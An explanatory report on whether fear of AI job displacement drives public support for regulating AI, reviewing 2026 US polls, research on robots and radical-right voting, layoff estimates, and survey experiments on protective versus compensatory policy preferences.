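# How fear of AI job loss and concentrated power drives public support for regulating AI

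## How fear of job loss could lead to regulation

Artificial intelligence (AI) now writes text and computer code, answers customers and summarises documents, all work that used to need a person. Many people expect it to cause job displacement, the loss of jobs because machines or software take over the work, and large majorities want governments to regulate it. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviews surveys on both points. In 2023, 53% of US adults and 64% of UK adults expected AI to raise unemployment. In a worldwide survey in 2022, 71% disagreed with the statement that AI regulation is not needed.

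The figures do not establish that people want rules because they fear for jobs. Someone can worry about layoffs but want AI regulated for a different reason, such as privacy, faked videos or dislike of large technology companies. A person who distrusts new technology in general may also give the gloomy answer to every poll question.

Fear of job loss can lead to regulation only if five things happen. People must believe that AI will take their own or other people's jobs. That belief must lead them to prefer certain rules. They must care enough about those rules to put them ahead of other issues. Unions, parties or other organisations must press for the rules. Legislators must pass them into law.

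A poll on regulation measures only the preference in this chain. To test whether the belief causes the preference, researchers often use survey experiments, in which they show randomly chosen groups different texts or scenarios and compare the answers. They need other evidence, such as votes, union contracts and bills, to find out whether anyone acts on the preference.

### What people may mean by "regulating AI"

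A respondent who favours "regulating AI" may want companies to be required to test powerful systems for dangerous behaviour before release. Another may want employers to consult staff before they bring in new software, or a tax on firms that replace workers. A third may want a ban, either on AI in a particular trade or on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all mental work.

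Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, let Americans and Canadians choose up to three of ten policies for managing the downsides of technological change. One was "regulating AI". The others were a tax on automation and AI, subsidies to protect jobs in exposed companies, retraining, education, more social spending, a basic income, and limits on trade and on two kinds of immigration. Because the tax and the subsidies were listed separately, people who picked "regulating AI" presumably meant something else by it, but their answers do not show whether that was safety testing, a limit on layoffs or stricter privacy law.

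These demands can be divided into three types. Protective policies slow, limit or tax the use of AI so that existing jobs last longer. Compensatory policies pay people who lose out, for example through unemployment benefit or a basic income (a regular payment to everyone, in work or not). Adaptive policies educate and train workers for different jobs. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar distinction between compensatory and protective policies, but calls the latter "protectionist". Only protective policies restrict AI itself. A bookkeeper's fear for her job could therefore lead her to want higher unemployment benefit without asking for AI to be regulated.

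Some AI rules don't protect jobs. Safety testing, for example, is often a response to existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A system could pass all such tests and still replace call centre workers.

Fear of job loss also comes in two forms. Personal concern is worry about one's own job, and societal concern is worry about jobs in the country as a whole. The two can differ widely. Dreksler and colleagues cite a UK survey from May 2023 in which 64% of adults expected robotics and AI to cause net job losses, while 14% worried about their current job. Occupational exposure is a separate measure, which economists calculate by estimating how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do, without asking workers what they fear. Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues. A voter can want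 AI regulated but still choose between candidates based on prices or immigration, which gives the candidates little reason to act on AI.

### Machine-breaking in industrial England

Fear of displacement has led to protective policies before, even without a public vote. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) report in *Political machinery* that rulers before the Industrial Revolution often banned labour-saving technology because they feared unrest.

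Britain's government then took the opposite course. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46% but real wages rose by only 14%, and hand-loom weavers' incomes collapsed. Sawyers burned down the first steam-powered sawmill, in Limehouse, in 1768, and riots against machines followed in Lancashire in 1779. The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, workers who smashed textile machinery during the risings of 1811–13. That force was larger than the army Wellington had taken to the Peninsula War in 1808. In the "Captain Swing" riots of the 1830s, unrest was about 50% more likely in places that had adopted threshing machines.

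These workers believed that machines were taking their livelihood, wanted the machines stopped, and cared enough to risk facing soldiers. They also sent Parliament many petitions. The government considered mechanisation vital to Britain's position in trade and refused their demands. Frey and colleagues ask whether the Industrial Revolution could have happened if ordinary workers had been able to vote. This can't be tested, but workers in the rich democracies could vote when industrial robots arrived.

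### Industrial robots and votes for the radical right

Frey and colleagues studied the 2016 US presidential election. They calculated how many robots each industry had added per thousand workers between 2011 and 2015, then used those figures to score 722 local labour markets by their mix of industries, so a town full of car plants scored high. They compared the scores with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties.

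Before controlling for other factors, one more robot per thousand workers was associated with a Republican gain of about 2 percentage points. The figure fell to about 0.5 after controlling for demographics, manufacturing, offshoring, Chinese imports, routine work and differences between states. Because a local slump might have influenced both robot purchases and votes, another estimate used each area's industries in 1980, long before the robots arrived, and put the gain at 1.3 points.

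Using the 1.3 estimate, they calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency, if robot exposure had grown 95% less. That result is fragile because her margin in Pennsylvania would have been only a hundredth of a percentage point, and under the 0.5 estimate Donald Trump would still have won both Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. The evidence linking robots to Republican gains is much stronger than the evidence that robots decided the election.

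Western Europe shows a similar pattern. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) covers 83 elections in 14 countries between 1993 and 2016. To rule out local causes of robot adoption, it uses the pace at which the same industries adopted robots in other countries. A one-standard-deviation increase in a region's exposure to robots (a typical step up from the average) raised the vote share of radical-right parties by 1.8 percentage points, a large effect for parties that averaged 5.7%.

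They also looked at individuals. Current occupation is a poor measure of a person's exposure to automation, because a car worker who lost his job to a robot and now cleans a restaurant would count as safe. So they estimated which occupation each person would probably have held in the early 1990s, given their age, sex, education and region. They then measured exposure by combining how easily machines could do that work with how fast the person's country was adopting robots. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure raised the probability of voting for the radical right by 2.8 percentage points when they used experts' ratings of how automatable each job was, and by 1.3 points when they used workers' own perceptions.

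The published version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), found that the effect of robot exposure on radical-right support remained after controlling for globalization, hostility to immigrants, traditional values and threats to social status. Radical-right voting was 3.5 points higher among people at the 75th percentile of exposure than among those at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the three work.

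So automation did shift votes, but hardly towards regulating automation. Trump barely mentioned technology in the 2016 campaign. European radical-right parties made general promises of protection and of "taking back control", which sometimes included a tax on companies that adopt robots but focused much more on trade and immigration. Voters exposed to automation did not move to the left either, although workers at risk tend to favour more redistribution. Anelli and colleagues suggest several reasons. Governments short of money could no longer promise much compensation, and the mainstream parties had come to hold similar positions on welfare. Unions, which used to tie factory workers to left parties, had lost members as the factories automated. The decline of unions matters for whether fear leads to law, because they are among the organisations best placed to turn workers' worries about automation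 into demands for regulation.

### Why trade and immigration took the blame

Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, conclude from earlier research that workers still blame their economic insecurity more on trade and immigration than on automation. The two main explanations are compatible. Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc, in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, argue that people react to who gains from an economic shock, and automation doesn't visibly benefit a group of outsiders the way moving a factory abroad benefits foreign workers. Borwein and colleagues put more weight on politicians, who steered anger about automation towards trade, offshoring and migration because many voters already resented foreigners.

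In three studies, Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at MIT, told participants that automation threatened jobs more than trade or immigration did. Their views on trade and immigration did not shift, as Axios reported in *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). One possible reason is that much opposition to immigration has little to do with jobs, so learning about automation would not change it.

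Ignorance cannot be the full explanation. In 2014 pollsters for the Kaiser Family Foundation, the *New York Times* and CBS News asked 1,002 jobless Americans aged 25 to 54 why they were out of work. Frey and colleagues report that 35% gave technology as a reason and 32% gave jobs going overseas. In 2017 the Pew Research Center found that 58% of US adults wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could replace with machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper than people, and 85% favoured restricting machines to dangerous jobs.

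A majority therefore supported protective policies years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. But either the issue wasn't a priority for voters or politicians weren't willing to campaign on it, and probably both were true.

Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who sought the Democratic nomination for president in 2020, campaigned on technological unemployment and proposed to pay every American adult $1,000 a month. Antoniades and colleagues cite his failure to win broad support as a sign that the danger of being replaced moves people less in real elections than in survey experiments, where researchers ask them to imagine it. That is a fair warning about the experiments, but the campaign is weak evidence about support for regulation. A little-known candidate can lose for many reasons, and Yang mainly proposed to compensate people for automation, while no candidate proposed to limit it.

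### Why AI may be different

Automation by robots mostly affected workers in the middle of the skill range who did routine tasks. AI threatens a broader group, including office workers with more education and higher incomes, and Borwein and colleagues expect this to raise the stakes for politicians. They also think the populists who gained a great deal from the backlash against globalization showed their rivals and successors how many votes an economic shock can win. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues ask whether AI will set off a backlash like the one against globalization.

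The first election data on AI differ from the data on robots. Antoniades and colleagues compared US counties in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections and found that Democrats gained where employers were hiring for AI jobs. An increase of one standard deviation in this demand was associated with an increase of 3.4 percentage points in the Democratic vote share. They attribute the gain to moderates who rewarded the party in the White House for a better local economy, and to educated newcomers who already leaned left. Because this is an effect of jobs that AI created, it gives little idea of how a paralegal or a programmer will vote after losing a job to AI.

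Office and professional workers may also be harder to turn against foreigners. They often hold more liberal cultural views than manual workers, so Borwein and colleagues think the politics that parties used during earlier automation may appeal to them less. A party that wanted their votes would then have more reason to talk about AI itself. In the United States, however, the Trump administration has allied itself with the big AI companies, while many Republican voters expect AI to replace workers. The same researchers think Republican politicians could deal with this conflict by directing voters' anxiety towards immigration again.

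## What surveys show about job fears and support for regulation

In 2026 polls, between 64% and 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. Between 18% and 41% of workers thought they would probably lose their own job to technology, or worried that they might. Roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of adults wanted more regulation of AI. The ranges are wide mainly because the pollsters asked different questions.

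Poll results also depend on how pollsters find respondents. In a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random from almost the whole population, and nobody can volunteer. The Pew Research Center, Gallup and the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research recruit standing panels this way, while Quinnipiac University's interviewers call random telephone numbers. YouGov uses an opt-in panel of people who signed up to answer surveys, and weights their answers to match the population by age, race, education and past vote. This usually works well enough for questions on which most people agree, but less well for rare experiences, because a few careless respondents can produce a 2% result.

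### Most people expect fewer jobs

In a Pew survey of 3,488 adults conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024 (McClain and Park, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). Only 5% expected more jobs, 10% expected little difference and 14% were not sure. In a survey by Gallup and Bentley University, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025 (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026).

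*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports the steepest rise in the share of adults who expect AI to reduce job opportunities, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. From 19 to 23 March, interviewers asked 1,397 adults whether advances in AI were likely to bring "a decrease in the number of job opportunities for people", an increase, or not much of a difference. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April, and 64% expected the "total number of jobs available in the United States" to fall.

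The polls agree more closely when people who gave no opinion are excluded. In YouGov's poll, 18% chose "not sure", as did 14% in Pew's, while only 5% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Among the rest, about 78% in YouGov's poll, 83% in Pew's and 74% in Quinnipiac's expected fewer jobs. Gallup's 79% is in the middle of that range.

A general dislike of AI could explain some of these answers, but Pew's trend suggests it doesn't explain all of them. The share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and was still 52% in 2026, but expectations of job loss kept rising after 2024. Other polls are more consistent with a general dislike. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% in Quinnipiac's polls, and a similar measure of Gallup's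 rose from 31% to 39%. So at least part of the new pessimism about jobs probably reflects a more negative view of AI in general.

### Fewer fear for their own job

Gallup has tracked workers' concern about their own jobs the longest. It asks US workers how likely their job is to disappear within five years because of new technology, automation, robots or AI. Gallup found that 13% thought this very or somewhat likely in 2019 and 14% after the release of ChatGPT, when seven in ten employees never used AI at work. The share was 15% in 2025 and 18% in 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The 2026 figure comes from 23,717 employees surveyed between 4 and 19 February, according to *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026).

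Other pollsters found much higher figures in the same few weeks. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports the highest, from a nationally representative survey of 1,330 adult citizens. The table gives the share of workers in each poll.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | What workers told the pollster | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Kemp | 4–19 February | Very or somewhat likely that technology will eliminate their job within five years | 18% |
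| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March | Very or somewhat concerned that AI may make their job obsolete | 30% |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will cost them their job, or some of their hours or salary | 36% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March | Very or somewhat worried that AI will cost them their job or some of their hours | 41% |

Gallup asks people to predict whether they will lose their jobs, while Annenberg asks whether they worry about it. Someone with a mortgage may worry about a layoff even if they think it is unlikely. Annenberg also counts people who fear only a cut in hours, whereas Gallup counts only those who expect to lose their whole job within five years. Gallup's question covers every kind of new technology, which ought to raise its figure, but that figure is still the lowest.

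The 23-point gap between Gallup and Annenberg is several times the margin of error, but wording may not explain all of it because the polls also used different samples and methods. Asking each question to a random half of the same sample would isolate the effect of wording. In spring 2026, a newspaper could truthfully report that either one in five or two in five workers feared for their job, depending on which poll it cited.

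The partisan gap in job fears also differs between polls. In Annenberg's survey, 50% of employed Democrats were worried, compared with 32% of Republicans. In Quinnipiac's, 24% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans were concerned. Annenberg counts independents who lean towards a party as part of that party, and Quinnipiac interviewed only 800 employed people, which makes its party figures less reliable. It is therefore unclear whether Democrats fear for their own jobs more than Republicans do.

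### Why people worry more about the country than themselves

Quinnipiac found that 70% of adults were pessimistic about job opportunities and 30% of workers were concerned about their own job. The gap was wider in the 2023 UK survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite.

The two answers are consistent. Suppose AI eliminates one job in ten. Everyone could correctly predict fewer jobs, and nine workers in ten could correctly expect to keep theirs. The national questions don't measure how many jobs people expect to disappear, so a person who expects a 1% fall gives the same answer as one who expects a collapse. They also cover a longer period. Pew asks about the next 20 years, by the end of which many respondents will have retired, while Gallup asks people about their own jobs over the next five.

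Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, suggested that people are more willing to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out in it. YouGov's figures suggest that this optimism has limits. Of its respondents, 64% expected fewer jobs in the country, but only 41% of the workers among them expected fewer in their own industry, and 36% were concerned about their own job, hours or salary. If this optimism explained most of the difference, the biggest drop should come between the industry and the self, because workers would expect their colleagues to lose their jobs first. Instead, it comes between the country and the industry. The comparison is rough because the last question measures concern and the other two measure expectations.

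People also know their own workplace firsthand but learn about the national job market mostly from the news. So far, few have seen anyone lose a job to AI. In the YouGov survey, 74% said that neither they nor anyone they knew had lost work, hours or salary to it.

Many people may reasonably think that job losses from AI will fall on somebody else. Quinnipiac found that blue-collar workers were about as likely as white-collar workers to expect fewer job opportunities (73% and 71%), but less likely to be concerned about their own jobs (22% and 32%). Only 18% of blue-collar workers used AI at work, compared with 49% of white-collar workers. One exception is Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota. He told the Associated Press in *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, published by Fortune (2026), that his main worry about AI was job loss, including his own, and he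 pictured self-driving trucks running on Interstate 35 around the clock.

The questions about personal concern also miss people such as graduates who can't find a first job, because pollsters ask them only of workers. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% of Gen Z adults (born between 1997 and 2008) expected fewer job opportunities, the highest share of any generation, but only 26% of those with jobs were concerned about their own. The polls may understate personal concern among the young by leaving out those with the most to fear.

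### Age and the use of AI

Young adults' views have changed the most. McClain and Park show that the share of Americans under 30 who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share peaked at 59% in 2023 and then fell to 47%. The share of under-30s who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs also rose, from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, which brought them level with people aged 30 to 64. Americans aged 65 and over were less pessimistic, at 63%. Gallup found that the share of under-30s who expected fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a single year, while the share who expected AI to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%.

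Workers don't seem to worry less about AI as they get used to it. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis draws on four waves of Gallup data from 2023 to early 2026 and finds that employees who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear for their jobs. Even so, in most waves only 3% to 4% of all workers thought it "very likely" that technology would eliminate their job within five years. In Kemp's figures, fear was also more common among employees whose employer had adopted AI (23%) than among all employees (18%).

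Workers who use AI may fear for their jobs because of the kind of work they do, rather than because they use it. Programmers and marketers, for example, use AI a lot because it can do much of their work, which also gives them more reason to worry. Makridis matched workers to estimates of their occupations' exposure to AI and found that those in more exposed occupations were more likely to fear displacement, and that this gap began to widen in early 2026. Personal concern therefore follows exposure to some extent, although two workers with the same exposure can feel very differently about it.

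Makridis attributes much of that variation to managers. Employees who strongly agreed that their organization cared about their wellbeing, or that they felt respected, were six to seven points less likely to fear displacement. He followed the same workers over time, so fixed differences such as an anxious personality can't explain the result. But a company in trouble could also treat its staff worse while planning to cut them, which would produce the same pattern. Gallup sells management advice, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

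In October 2026, 40% of frequent AI users felt more hopeful than anxious about the technology and 26% felt more anxious than hopeful, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Among people who used AI rarely or never, 11% were more hopeful and 58% more anxious. Even so, a designer can like what an image generator does for her and still expect to lose her job to it.

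### How many want more regulation

When Quinnipiac asked in March 2026 whether the government was "doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not", 74% said it was not, up from 69% in April 2025. When Annenberg offered three answers, a smaller share, 65%, said the government had done "too little", while 26% said "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". Respondents who are fairly content, or haven't thought about it much, can choose Annenberg's middle answer, whereas Quinnipiac's question requires them to judge whether the government is doing enough. Only 13% told Quinnipiac that it was. On YouGov's five-point scale, 48% wanted AI "much more regulated" and another 27% wanted it somewhat more regulated, while 4% wanted less regulation.

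Navigator found that 66% of respondents favoured more regulation in October, up six points since December 2025. Majorities of frequent AI users (62%) and people who love AI (57%) also wanted more regulation. Annenberg found that 43% of people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country thought the government had done too little, compared with 83% of those who expected a very negative effect.

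Outside the United States, a 2022 worldwide survey reported by Dreksler and colleagues found 71% support for regulation. This is probably an underestimate, because respondents had to disagree with a statement to show their support, and people tend to agree with statements in surveys.

Majorities in both US parties want more regulation, but the distance between them depends on the question.

| Poll | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
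|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | Government is not doing enough | 74% | 88% | 59% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Government has done too little | 65% | 77% | 53% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Want more regulation | 66% | 74% | 61% |

The gap between the parties is 29 points in Quinnipiac's poll and 13 in Navigator's. Quinnipiac and Annenberg asked people to grade the government, and with Donald Trump as president, some Republicans may have defended it and some Democrats condemned it regardless of their views on AI. Navigator only asked whether people wanted more regulation or less. Opinion may also have shifted in the months between the polls, but the pattern suggests that the parties disagree less about regulating AI than about the president. They do differ on how dangerous AI is. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and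 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to protect US workers in its approach to AI, and about as many thought the same about keeping AI under human control. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave each answer. Overall, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

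In Quinnipiac's poll, people with a four-year degree were somewhat more likely than those without one to think the government was not doing enough (80% compared with 71%). The share of workers concerned about their own job was 30% in both groups.

In the same poll, groups that were more pessimistic about jobs were only slightly more supportive of regulation. Gen Z adults were 15 points more likely than baby boomers to expect fewer job opportunities, but only 4 points more likely to want the government to do more. Women were 9 points more pessimistic than men about jobs and 3 points more supportive of regulation. Between April 2025 and March 2026, pessimism about jobs rose by 14 points, while demand for regulation rose by only 5. If fear of job loss were the main source of that demand, support for regulation should differ more between these groups and should have risen more over time. This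 evidence is only suggestive, because group averages can hide a stronger link between the two opinions among individuals.

### Questions that leave out the cost

Support for regulation is highest when it seems to have no drawbacks. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's second *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* release (September 2026), 91% of respondents thought it important for the United States to establish "guardrails" for AI. The word implies that there is a danger to guard against, but doesn't commit anyone to a particular rule.

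Quinnipiac also asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were in favour. This is a better question because it includes a possible drawback. But most Americans already think AI is developing too quickly, so they would see a slowdown as a benefit. A pollster could test support further by asking about rules that might delay something people want from AI, such as new medical treatments. In Annenberg's survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research.

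People tend to prefer slowing AI development to stopping it. Quinnipiac found that 47% wanted US companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same preference.

The AP-NORC questions about priorities have a similar weakness, because respondents rated each goal separately and could call every one very important. The answers are still somewhat informative, since respondents didn't rate everything highly. About half called promoting innovation very important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China.

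People are also less sure about specific laws, and many who want AI regulated have not yet decided who should do it. When YouGov asked whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI rules, 40% were opposed, 31% were in favour and 30% were not sure. That is nearly three times the share who were unsure whether they wanted more regulation.

### Polls with a sponsor

Campaigns, advocacy groups and companies pay for polls too, often because they hope to use the results. They can shape the results without making up data. For example, they can describe the harms of AI just before asking about regulation, bundle a popular idea with a less popular one, or ask twenty questions and publish only the five results that help them.

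Navigator, a polling project with Democratic ties, publishes "message guidance" alongside its surveys. Its overall figure of 66% support for regulation looks sound, since it is almost the same as Annenberg's 65% and lower than the figures from Quinnipiac and YouGov. Its party figures are more unusual, because they show independents as less supportive of regulation than Republicans (56% against 61%), whereas independents in the Annenberg and Quinnipiac polls were much closer to Democrats.

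Some of its questions also combine several concerns in one answer. When Navigator asked people to choose their two greatest concerns about AI, 35% chose its effect on the economy, an option whose description covered job losses, a stock market bubble and a possible crash. The 35% may therefore include people worried only about their pension funds, so an advocate who cited it as the share of Americans most worried about jobs could mislead readers.

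Survey results are more credible when they run against the sponsor's interest. Gallup has surveyed Gen Z with GSV Ventures, which invests in education technology and would presumably welcome enthusiastic young users. The surveys found young adults becoming more negative about AI even as they adopted it. Trends can also be more reliable than levels, because a slanted question should bias each survey by about the same amount if its wording doesn't change. The six-point rise in Navigator's results since December 2025 is therefore useful evidence even for a reader who distrusts the 66% figure.

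### Are the fears ahead of the evidence?

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. That is low by historical standards. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs count of 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month and, in total, roughly one layoff for every 800 employed Americans. Goldman also estimates that data center construction has added 319,000 jobs during the AI boom, but people laid off from jobs such as copywriting are unlikely to get them.

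There is also no sign of a sudden wave of AI layoffs. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that companies blamed AI for only about 1,200 layoffs in October. Gallup found that about 21% of employees reported layoffs at their company in early 2026, but they generally didn't think AI was the cause (Fox Business, *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*).

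Goldman's count of 208,000 AI-linked layoffs could be too high or too low. It depends on what companies tell the public, and Goldman has not shown how it compiles the number, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*. Executives may credit AI for cuts caused by weak sales because that sounds better to investors, or they may deny AI's role to avoid a backlash. When Microsoft cut 4,800 positions, it said that AI was not replacing them.

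Goldman's count of layoffs misses the jobs that companies can avoid filling by using AI. On these figures alone, the public is far more worried than the damage so far would justify. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. Both groups attribute the shortfall to people companies never hired. Even if AI explained only a fifth of it, that would be 300,000 jobs, more than all the layoffs that companies have blamed on AI.

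AI may explain less of the decline than the estimate suggests. The estimate assumes that white-collar hiring would otherwise have kept growing at its old pace, but many technology companies overhired during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. The decline began only five months after ChatGPT's release, too early for many employers to have replaced staff with it. Burning Glass and RAISE US themselves call AI a possible cause.

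Evidence about young workers strengthens the case. In August 2026 Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than expected, Faisal reports. Unemployment among young technology workers has risen above the average for their industry. Goldman's analysts wrote in August that the effect on hiring was clearly visible but limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. By late October they saw it spreading to finance, telecoms and administrative services.

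This fits the polls better than the layoff figures do. Expectations of job loss have risen fastest among young people, who depend most on companies hiring. People in secure jobs can also be right both to feel safe and to think that their children will struggle to find work. The match isn't proof, though, because young adults also follow news and social media full of predictions that AI will take entry-level jobs.

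The polls cover the next five, ten or twenty years, so low unemployment today can't show that people are wrong. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman, expects AI to displace about one worker in 11 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). That is half the share of employees who told Gallup they would probably lose their job to technology within five years, but at least twice the share who thought it very likely. Goldman expects employers to keep hiring and firing few people for another year (Lichtenberg, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). Briggs found that companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns. If that pattern holds, many of the layoffs will come together in the next recession, when new jobs will be hardest to find.

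## What people who fear job loss want governments to do

Political economists long expected workers who might lose their jobs to ask for policies that would compensate them, because they thought of the welfare state as a form of insurance. Suppose a worker would pay €500 a year in extra tax and receive €10,000 if she lost her job. If her chance of losing it in a given year is above 5%, she can expect to receive more than she pays. She may want the benefit even at a lower risk, since she could lose her home if her income suddenly fell. Her support for unemployment benefit should rise with her risk of losing her job, whether the threat comes from robots, imports or a factory closure.

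Gallego and colleagues cite a good deal of evidence for this theory. For example, Thewissen and Rueda (2019) found that Europeans in routine jobs, which are easier to automate, supported government action to reduce inequality more strongly than others did. But researchers had usually studied protective and compensatory policies separately, so they could not tell which of the two a worried worker would ask for.

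Many people who fear losing their jobs to machines may want governments to restrict the technology rather than compensate them. Unemployment benefit replaces only part of a wage for a limited time, while someone who keeps their job also keeps their occupation and colleagues. Computers have mostly displaced middle-income workers, who may expect to pay more in tax for benefits than they receive. They may also believe, rightly or wrongly, that the money will go to other people.

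### Worried workers in Spain

In November and December 2018, Gallego and colleagues surveyed 3,100 people in the Spanish workforce online. They asked whether the government should accelerate or slow down the adoption of new technology at work. They also asked two questions about compensation, one on unemployment benefits and one on public services and social benefits, and mentioned in both that it would mean higher taxes. Before these questions, they asked a random third of the sample how they thought technology would affect their job prospects over the next five years.

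About 53% of respondents expected positive consequences for themselves, and 19% expected negative ones. In a control group that went straight to the policy questions, 66% wanted faster adoption and fewer than 5% wanted it slower.

On a 100-point scale from "accelerate a lot" to "slow down a lot", the most worried workers were 28 points closer to "slow down a lot" than the least worried, after controlling for income, occupation and other characteristics. That is a strong relationship, but it amounts to about one step on a five-point question. Since few people wanted a slowdown, many of the worried workers were probably neutral about new technology while others were enthusiastic. Worried and unworried workers answered the two compensation questions similarly.

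Occupational exposure mattered less than concern. Workers whose tasks machines could do more easily favoured slowing technology down somewhat more, but this difference largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for concern. The researchers also used the questions about job prospects as an experiment. Among people likely to be pessimistic, thinking about technology before giving their policy views raised support for a slowdown but did not change views on compensation.

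The wording may have exaggerated the contrast, because it tied higher benefits to higher taxes but gave a slowdown no apparent cost. A worried worker on a tight budget might have been rejecting the tax. Compensation wasn't unpopular, as average support for higher unemployment benefits in the control group was 6.1 out of 10. Fear of technology didn't add to that support, but worried workers hadn't turned against benefits.

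### Four views of AI in the United States and Canada

The Spanish survey was about new technology in general. In November 2023, Borwein and colleagues surveyed 6,056 people, about half of them American and half Canadian, about generative AI, which produces text or images. Everyone watched a short video showing how an employee might use ChatGPT to write a press release or answer a customer. They then read about a company that had adopted generative AI and answered eight questions. Four were about how the company's profits would change, along with the demand for its products, their quality and their price. The other four were about whether AI would make workers better at their jobs or replace them, and how it would affect wages, hiring and inequality between people in the same occupation.

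To find common patterns in the answers, the researchers used latent class analysis. This method assumes that the sample contains a few hidden groups, each with its own typical answers. If $\pi_k$ is the share of people in group $k$ and $y_j$ is the answer to question $j$, the probability of a particular set of eight answers is

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_8)=\sum_{k=1}^{4}\pi_k\prod_{j=1}^{8}P(y_j\mid k)$$

The software searches for the group sizes and answer probabilities that best fit the responses. It then estimates how likely each person is to belong to each group. Someone who expects AI to replace workers, cut wages and make products worse probably belongs to the group where those answers are common. The researchers chose four groups because adding more improved the fit only slightly.

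| Group | Share | What they expect from AI | Policies they lean towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituters | 37.5% | Companies profit, but AI replaces workers' skills, wages and hiring fall, and products get worse and dearer | Taxing and regulating AI, reducing immigration |
| Complementers | 33.5% | AI makes workers better at their jobs and improves products, but hiring falls and prices rise | Education and reskilling, and also limits on trade |
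| Uncertains | 17% | They mostly answer "don't know" | Less inclined than Complementers to limit trade |
| Skeptics | 12% | AI makes little difference to anything | Few policies of any kind, apart from reducing immigration |

The last column shows only which policies each group favoured more or less than others did. Regulating AI and reskilling workers were the most popular policies across the groups, so Substituters and Complementers disagreed more about priorities than about whether to act.

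Complementers also tended to expect less hiring, so fear of fewer jobs can't fully explain the disagreement. The groups differ more clearly on whether AI makes a worker's skills more valuable or unnecessary. Someone who expects their skills to become more valuable has a good reason to train, while someone who expects the opposite may think training would prepare them for another job that AI will take.

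Respondents could choose only three of the ten policies. A Substituter who picked an AI tax, regulation and lower immigration could not also pick higher unemployment benefit, even if she supported it. The results are therefore better evidence of people's priorities than of all the policies they would accept.

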